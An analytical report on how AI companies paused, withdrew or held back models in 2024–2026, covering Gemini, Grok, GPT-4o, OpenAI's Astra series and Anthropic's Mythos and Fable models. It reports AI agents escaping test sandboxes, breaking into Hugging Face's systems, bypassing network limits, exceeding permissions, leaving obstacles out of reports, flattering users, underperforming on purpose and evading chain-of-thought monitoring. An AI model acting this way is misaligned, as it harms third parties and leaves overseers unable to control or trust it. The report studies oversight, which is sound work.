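Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce players of only one ethnicity, but it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

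Google was well placed to stop quickly. Anyone could see the fault in a single picture, the feature was new, and the company could switch off one kind of image without losing the rest. Google was under pressure to keep up with Microsoft and OpenAI, but the feature was embarrassing it in front of the customers it wanted to win.

When it paused the feature, Google said that an improved version would return "soon", but Raghavan gave no date and promised significant improvements and extensive testing first. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and more thorough testing, which suggests that the company saw the launch process as part of the problem. Neither man explained which tests the original feature had passed or whether anyone had raised doubts about it.

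### xAI's restrictions on Grok's image editing

In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tools of its Grok chatbot after people used them to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the company first acted on 9 January, a few weeks after the tool became notorious. From then on, users of the social network X needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images with Grok, though the separate Grok app remained free.

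Limiting the feature to subscribers was meant to prevent anonymous abuse, since subscribers are easier to identify, but they could still make the same images. According to Nolan (2026), critics including lawmakers and victims called the restriction insulting and "not effective".

ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) dates a broader restriction to 14 January, when the company announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from making explicit edits to pictures of real people for all users, including subscribers. DW reports that the block on newly generated images applied only in places where such images are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images on X, so the earlier subscription rule was not fully working. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European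 Union and California had opened investigations.

xAI could have switched off all editing of pictures of people while it built better safeguards, as Google had done with Gemini's images of people. That would have stopped harmless edits too. Instead it added restrictions one at a time while the abuse continued. Small steps like these also let a company wait to see whether the criticism dies down.

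The people harmed by the images were often not Grok's customers. The users who made the images got what they asked for, so their ratings and A/B tests might not have revealed a problem. The pressure to stop had to come from journalists, governments and the people in the images.

| Case | First known warning | Who raised it | First action | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Before the launch in April 2025 | Testers, then users | New system prompt on 27 April, two days after the full rollout; rollback from 28 April | The March version, also sycophantic |
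| GPT-4o itself | March 2025 | Users writing to executives | Removed on 7 August, about five months later | GPT-5; GPT-4o returned for paying users until February 2026 |
| Gemini's images of people | February 2024 | Users on X | Paused on 22 February, within days | Other images, with a promise of an improved version |
| Grok's image editing | Weeks before 9 January 2026 | Victims, lawmakers and the press | Subscription rule on 9 January; broader block on 14 January | Most image tools, for subscribers |

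Companies acted fastest when a fault embarrassed them in front of their own users, and more slowly when users liked the product or when the people harmed weren't users. Four cases from three companies can't establish a general pattern. The companies are also managed differently, and a warning that looks obvious now may have been one of many at the time.

### What the public accounts leave out

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts, so someone who read only that post would have concluded that nobody had noticed anything before the launch. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the post as "relatively thin". OpenAI mentioned the testers in a longer post three days later, which Willison welcomed.

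The longer post still leaves out much of what readers need to judge the decision. OpenAI did not say who made it, how many testers had doubts, or how large the gains in the A/B test were. It described the restored version as more balanced, which was true compared with HH, but did not repeat Altman's admission that earlier updates had the same fault. Companies have legal reasons to be brief, especially about who knew what, because a frank account can become evidence in a lawsuit. Journalists can fill some of these gaps, but their sources are often anonymous and may be motivated by old disagreements.

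Incident databases that draw on the news have similar gaps. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds from news articles. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, attributes GPT-4o's retirement to concerns about psychological harm. That matches what insiders told the Journal but not the reasons OpenAI gave publicly. Anyone who counts such entries as safety withdrawals is relying on the press's interpretation of the company's motives.

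Because known cases over-represent public failures, a careful company can look careless. Suppose a company's testers have doubts about 50 updates in a year. The company shelves 45 of them and launches the other five, and two of those go wrong in public. Outsiders then know of two cases, and in both the company ignored its testers, although it had listened to them nine times out of ten. A company that almost never listened could produce the same two cases. To tell the two companies apart, outsiders would need a record of every update that testers had doubts about, including the ones that were shelved.

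Faults that users enjoy may never become public cases. The April update drew ridicule because its flattery was blatant. If it had been slightly subtler, users might have kept giving it good ratings, and OpenAI might have concluded from the launch that its testers worried too much.

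## Case report of OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, delayed a model called Astra and cancelled the release of Astra's first update. Unlike the chatbot withdrawals, these decisions mostly affected models the public had not yet used. Most of the warning signs came from OpenAI's own tests and monitoring.

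### Signals missed before the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by running them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some escaped to the internet. While looking for the test's answers, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

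OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI connected them to the break-in, and it told the public the next day.

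The restart in July looks more like poor communication than escalation of commitment. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, so they fixed the fault they could see. They also had no launch of this research model to defend. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse, because the staff on call had already found the message board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

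### The two-week training pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these runs one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the research model.

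Customers noticed none of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that had a smaller part in the break-in, stayed on sale. OpenAI had run the July tests without the safeguards on its public products, and it concluded from later testing that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, it had good reason to keep the public version available.

OpenAI had not published a rule requiring a training pause after an incident of this kind. It did have a rule based on a model's capabilities, and several critics thought the research model had already triggered it.

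### The Critical threshold for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
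- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

At that level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard".

In Fortune, Nolan (2026) asked outside experts whether the models behind the July incident met this definition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the research model appeared to. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition, but added that the attacks might not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

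Johnson's doubt applies only to the first condition. A model can also qualify under the second, which doesn't mention severity. The agents had reportedly worked for days without human direction, but someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it apparently never gave the research model that rating.

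### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, let the rest continue, and began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools.

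Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company was prioritizing safety research in the move to the new, more secure systems. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had held back, but some smaller experiments remained on hold.

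On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August slowdown a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking how a model will behave to determine how long such efforts last. Anthropic had said days earlier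 that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous AI. He told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge. His view is compatible with Freedman's because they were judging the pause against different aims. A month's delay might make Astra safer but do little about the next five models.

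### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards did.

OpenAI also had reasons to release Astra soon. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, and it expected other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities. To limit misuse, it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

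Astra's published test results were much better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

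These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to withhold Astra. If each attempt to trick the model were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards might catch the attacker, so the true risk could be much lower. A perfect score also leaves some doubt, because a model that would attack the surrounding systems in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of making no attempt in 100 tests.

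A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could also perform badly on purpose without being caught when researchers told it to. Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety-related tasks it didn't like. OpenAI's overall tests still found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, but hidden underperformance could distort such results.

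Arguably, the framework worked as written. Under the framework, OpenAI should start building safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and the company did so 25 days before it formally declared that Astra had crossed one. It paused work that fell short of its new requirements, tested the safeguards and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did not promise in the framework to keep a Critical model unreleased.

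One can also argue that the threshold did not constrain OpenAI. The company had promised to "halt further development", yet some Astra training and testing continued throughout August. OpenAI had not settled beforehand what Critical safeguards should look like. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, said the company had not yet worked out its response. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when Astra arrived. By the time it declared the threshold crossed, it had also judged its safeguards sufficient, so the formal promise to halt never stopped any work.

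Because of the threshold, OpenAI added monitoring and held back work. But the company had set only the condition for stopping in advance, and it wrote the conditions for resuming while it had a valuable model waiting for release. A company can set those conditions honestly and still be too lenient, for the same reasons that a team may set itself a generous limit before a launch.

### The September training pause

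OpenAI's next pause followed an incident during a training task on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access got around the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a documented argument that the training was safe enough to go ahead, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the first assumption was wrong.

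When an assumption in a safety case fails, staff have a strong reason to stop because they no longer have a sound argument for continuing. They don't have to prove that the training will cause harm. A safety case is not quite a stopping rule, though, because it may not specify what to do when an assumption fails. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools with its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further security testing.

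OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its reward system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI thus gave up its investment in the run rather than continuing in order to justify it. The decision would be more impressive if the run had been long and expensive, but OpenAI did not say how much it had spent.

Stopping the run took too long. An automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing by about two hours. To meet such a deadline, staff need to know that it applies and have a stop button that works. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a system that OpenAI later built to stop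 a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

The wider pause came on Friday 25 September, several days after the incident. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, they found publicly available financial information and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to mounting reports of such behaviour. OpenAI said it paused because of the gap in its network restrictions, but public pressure may have affected the pause's timing or scope.

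The pause lasted 11 days, according to ITHome. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed and other problems emerged.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released 25 days earlier. In early coverage, Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* described a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so the hold was in effect a cancellation.

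Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on the news agency AFP, Jain said the model didn't stay well enough within the scope and permissions of its tasks and didn't report its work to users well enough. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described the faults more bluntly as increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

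The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permissions and honestly reports it, the user has a chance to undo the damage, but an agent that leaves it out of its report may keep doing it for weeks. Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers would normally welcome. As with the flattery in the 2025 chatbot update, a quality that users value could hide or even cause a fault.

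The word "bar" suggests that OpenAI had a standard before it saw the results. After July, it had already started to require stronger evidence of good behaviour. But it has not published a score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed score or staff judged the results too poor after seeing them. It also isn't clear who made the final decision. Jain spoke for the company, and its safety advisers would normally make a recommendation to its leadership.

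The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will block a release for behaviour far short of a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its 2025 promise to act on qualitative signals when its measurements look good, because here the tests showed the problem.

Stopping was also fairly easy. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and few outsiders had built anything on the unreleased version, so holding it back was easier than withdrawing a product already in use. OpenAI was also due to join other AI executives at a meeting with President Trump the next day, and a company under pressure over safety may gain from being seen to hold a model back, though that doesn't make the decision wrong.

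On the day OpenAI held back the update, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra. Thanh Niên reports that the model strayed from safety rules more often in the institute's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. In OpenAI's own tests, it had behaved better than Sol. Both results could be correct if the institute used different tasks or safeguards, but the study was a warning sign that gave OpenAI a reason to look again at a model already in public use. OpenAI is not known to have restricted GPT-6 Astra in response.

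Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the hold but disagreed about what should follow. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought slowing down was beside the point. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

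### What the results for GPT-6.2 Astra reveal

Barez's warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, on 17 November, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which, judging by the name, is probably a test of whether a model hides the obstacles it meets.

According to the main findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

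OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times. For example, a 5% limit would explain all three decisions if GPT-6 Astra left out known obstacles in 2% of its reports, GPT-6.1 Astra in 8% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 4%. But if GPT-6.1 Astra's rate was also 4%, OpenAI must have loosened its limit or relied on other results, such as better behaviour on permissions. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not appear to have published test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a document for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in that series, but none for the cancelled model.

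OpenAI could publish those results without revealing much, since it doesn't sell the model. The results would show how bad a result has to be before the company stops, which is more useful to outsiders than another account of tests that a released model passed.

Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar safety, because as models improve, they face harder situations and the tests become more misleading. Safety may therefore decline even if scores stay steady. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed these results. It also adjusted both new models' refusals after finding that the models had become easier to trick.

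By then, the Critical rating no longer seemed exceptional. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave selected security customers GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model designed to find and attack software flaws. Both GPT-6.2 models were also rated Critical. Within 11 weeks of the first Critical release, OpenAI's everyday model had reached the level at which the company had promised to halt development. Better safeguards could justify this, but the threshold can no longer help staff decide which models need unusual caution. OpenAI would need a higher threshold for that.

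### Who decided when to resume

The four stops had different triggers, but OpenAI set the conditions for ending all of them.

| What stopped | Trigger | Limit set beforehand | What continued | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, from July | The Hugging Face incident | No published rule for such an incident | Public products | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks; longer for some large runs |
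| Astra's release and any Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out Critical capability | The Critical threshold | Astra work that met the standard | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | 27 days until release; some work restarted earlier or later |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models, in September | An agent reaching the internet during training | A safety case that assumed it couldn't | Work with less capable models | A confirmed repair and more security testing | 11 days; OpenAI abandoned the affected run |
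| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September | Poor results on permissions and honest reporting | A "bar" with no published score | GPT-6 Astra and other GPT-6.1 models | None published | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days |

OpenAI made the end of its training pauses depend on safety work and set no end date. This avoids the main weakness of a time limit, which can expire before anyone has fixed the problem. But conditions such as "sufficient" safeguards require a lot of judgement, and the people judging them also want the work to restart. The pauses may have been short because OpenAI moved many staff onto the repairs, as it said it had after July, or because its conditions were easy to meet.

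OpenAI currently requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's safety advisers and a board committee may review these decisions. They have the advantage of not having trained the model, but they still belong to the organisation that wants to release it. Barez argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Outside review is feasible, since METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out an independent investigation of how the models behaved in July. OpenAI could ask such a group to confirm that it has met its own conditions before it restarts a paused run.

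## Case report of Anthropic's delays and a withdrawal ordered by the US government

Anthropic held back a model for about four months in early 2026. In June, three days after Anthropic released a version to the public, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users, and the company responded by cutting off all users. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to slow down, but in November it announced that it was doing so, although it said no incident had prompted the decision.

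### The Mythos hold

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tech Trenches, a blog also critical of Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

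The hold ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which lacked some of them, to a smaller group.

Anthropic seems to have waited for better safeguards rather than for a set date. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. But as with OpenAI's Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the company met a standard or chose one afterwards, because Anthropic isn't known to have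 decided in February what result would end the hold.

The hold is still fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up income when it considers a danger serious. It lasted roughly four times as long as OpenAI's delay of Astra. But only Anthropic could estimate the lost income, and Amodei published that estimate months later, while defending the company's record.

Tech Trenches reports that, despite the hold, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The finished model stays on the company's computers during a hold, so the hold protects the public only if the company can control who uses the model.

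### The government's order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer rather than try to separate customers by nationality. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The US government has mostly used export controls on AI to restrict sales of chips and other hardware, and Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of it applying them to a particular AI model.

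The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had asked the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

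Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. The company aimed to make narrow jailbreaks of little use and broad ones hard to find, and to catch misuse through monitoring. To support that monitoring, it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

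If Anthropic's description is right, the order probably prevented little harm, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But a narrow jailbreak can be a warning sign that a broader one exists, and few people had time to look for one in three days. The government may also have had secret information. Outsiders can't say whether this was a false alarm, because nearly all the public details come from Anthropic, which has a new flagship product to defend.

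Outsiders can't rule out other motives for the June order either. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later designated the company a "supply chain risk", as Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* recounts. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the order, but people can only guess, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

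### The conditions for return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which would make sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the model.

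The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the conditions in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added in a public post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

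These conditions are promises about Anthropic's future conduct, and they did not require the models to pass a test. An outsider could not tell from them whether Fable 5 was any safer on 1 July than on 12 June, or whether officials had simply come to accept Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. The government also gained a say in releases unrelated to the original concern.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that security reviews of powerful models are reasonable, but wants the government to publish its thresholds and deadlines. She notes that export rules for encryption did something similar by stating the key length that triggered a review, so companies knew their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A published threshold for AI would be harder to write because a model's hacking ability,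 unlike key length, can't be measured in bits.

The order disrupted businesses that had already connected their products to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised them to search for every tool that might call the model, including those that switched to the newest version automatically.

### Anthropic's position in August

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

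Anthropic had also seen warning signs during cybersecurity tests, when several of its models got into real systems belonging to other organisations. According to Freedom Bunker, one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords and changed system settings. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs.

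None of this proves that Anthropic should have paused. Staff had accidentally given its models internet access, so the models had not broken out of an isolated environment, and a company can correct that kind of mistake without stopping all its work. But Anthropic's argument depended on staff applying the safeguards properly, and the accident showed that they sometimes don't.

METR, which tests AI models, later reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The criticism was serious because faster research leaves less time to notice a problem in one model before the company builds the next. In the bank inspections described earlier, outside examiners similarly tended to lower the ratings that banks had given their own loans.

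### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying other developers could use it to speed up their own work, so readers can't check the estimate.

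Five days after METR published this, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety framework for AI-accelerated progress. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet this threshold. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

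Acting on a forecast is sensible because a company that waits for proof of runaway progress may have little time left to respond. But crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, since its framework requires a delay only under certain conditions about its rivals. The threshold doesn't seem to have caused the training delay either. Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. It had made that decision at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met, though staff may have expected the threshold to be met.

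### The November measures as time limits

On 30 November, Amodei announced three restrictions in an essay that also called for new laws. Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and said it would wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research into making future models more capable.

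| Measure | What continues | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | Enough progress on security and alignment, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better filters for detecting misuse | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Safety, security and alignment work, once Anthropic approves the model for internal use | The calendar | Anthropic decides which models and research it covers |

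Only the 14-day wait depends purely on time, so it can end before anyone has shown that the new model is safe. If testers found a worrying result on day 13, the rule would still let researchers start using the model on day 15, although Anthropic could choose to wait longer. The company calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

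The exemption for safety work is reasonable, since safety staff need time with a model to find its faults. But safety work is hard to separate from capabilities research. If researchers used the new model to write software that detects errors in training data, for example, the software could make the next model both safer and more capable, and somebody at Anthropic would have to decide whether the exemption covered it.

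Anthropic has delayed training until at least January and will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory then. The minimum period gives staff time to work on safety and security. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, Business Standard) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But Anthropic has not published a level of security or alignment that would let training begin, and by January its staff will have been waiting at least six weeks to start.

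The pause in releases has no set end date. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Customers may not notice the pause for a while. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5. If it normally leaves about seven weeks between major releases, customers would not have expected another until late December.

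Better misuse filters may also fail to address what worries some of the company's own staff, because a filter that spots a customer asking for help with a cyberattack would not stop a model from ignoring its instructions. Six days before the essay, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests.

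Some of the employees thought developers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Axios didn't say how many employees it meant by "many", and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, these people had seen the unreleased models, and their doubts resemble those of the testers who found the 2025 ChatGPT update slightly off. There is probably more danger this time, and more people who could confirm it.

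### How much the delays slow AI down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of these restrictions using its own simulation of how better AI speeds up AI research. It compared when various milestones arrive with and without a restriction, and took the median over a wide range of possible futures. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

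A six-week delay would therefore push back the date that matters by only about 5% to 7% of that time. Lifland points out that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can, for example, improve their training methods before starting the run.

The 14-day wait is shorter but does better in the same simulation. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new model and interrupts the process by which one model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to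 a model.

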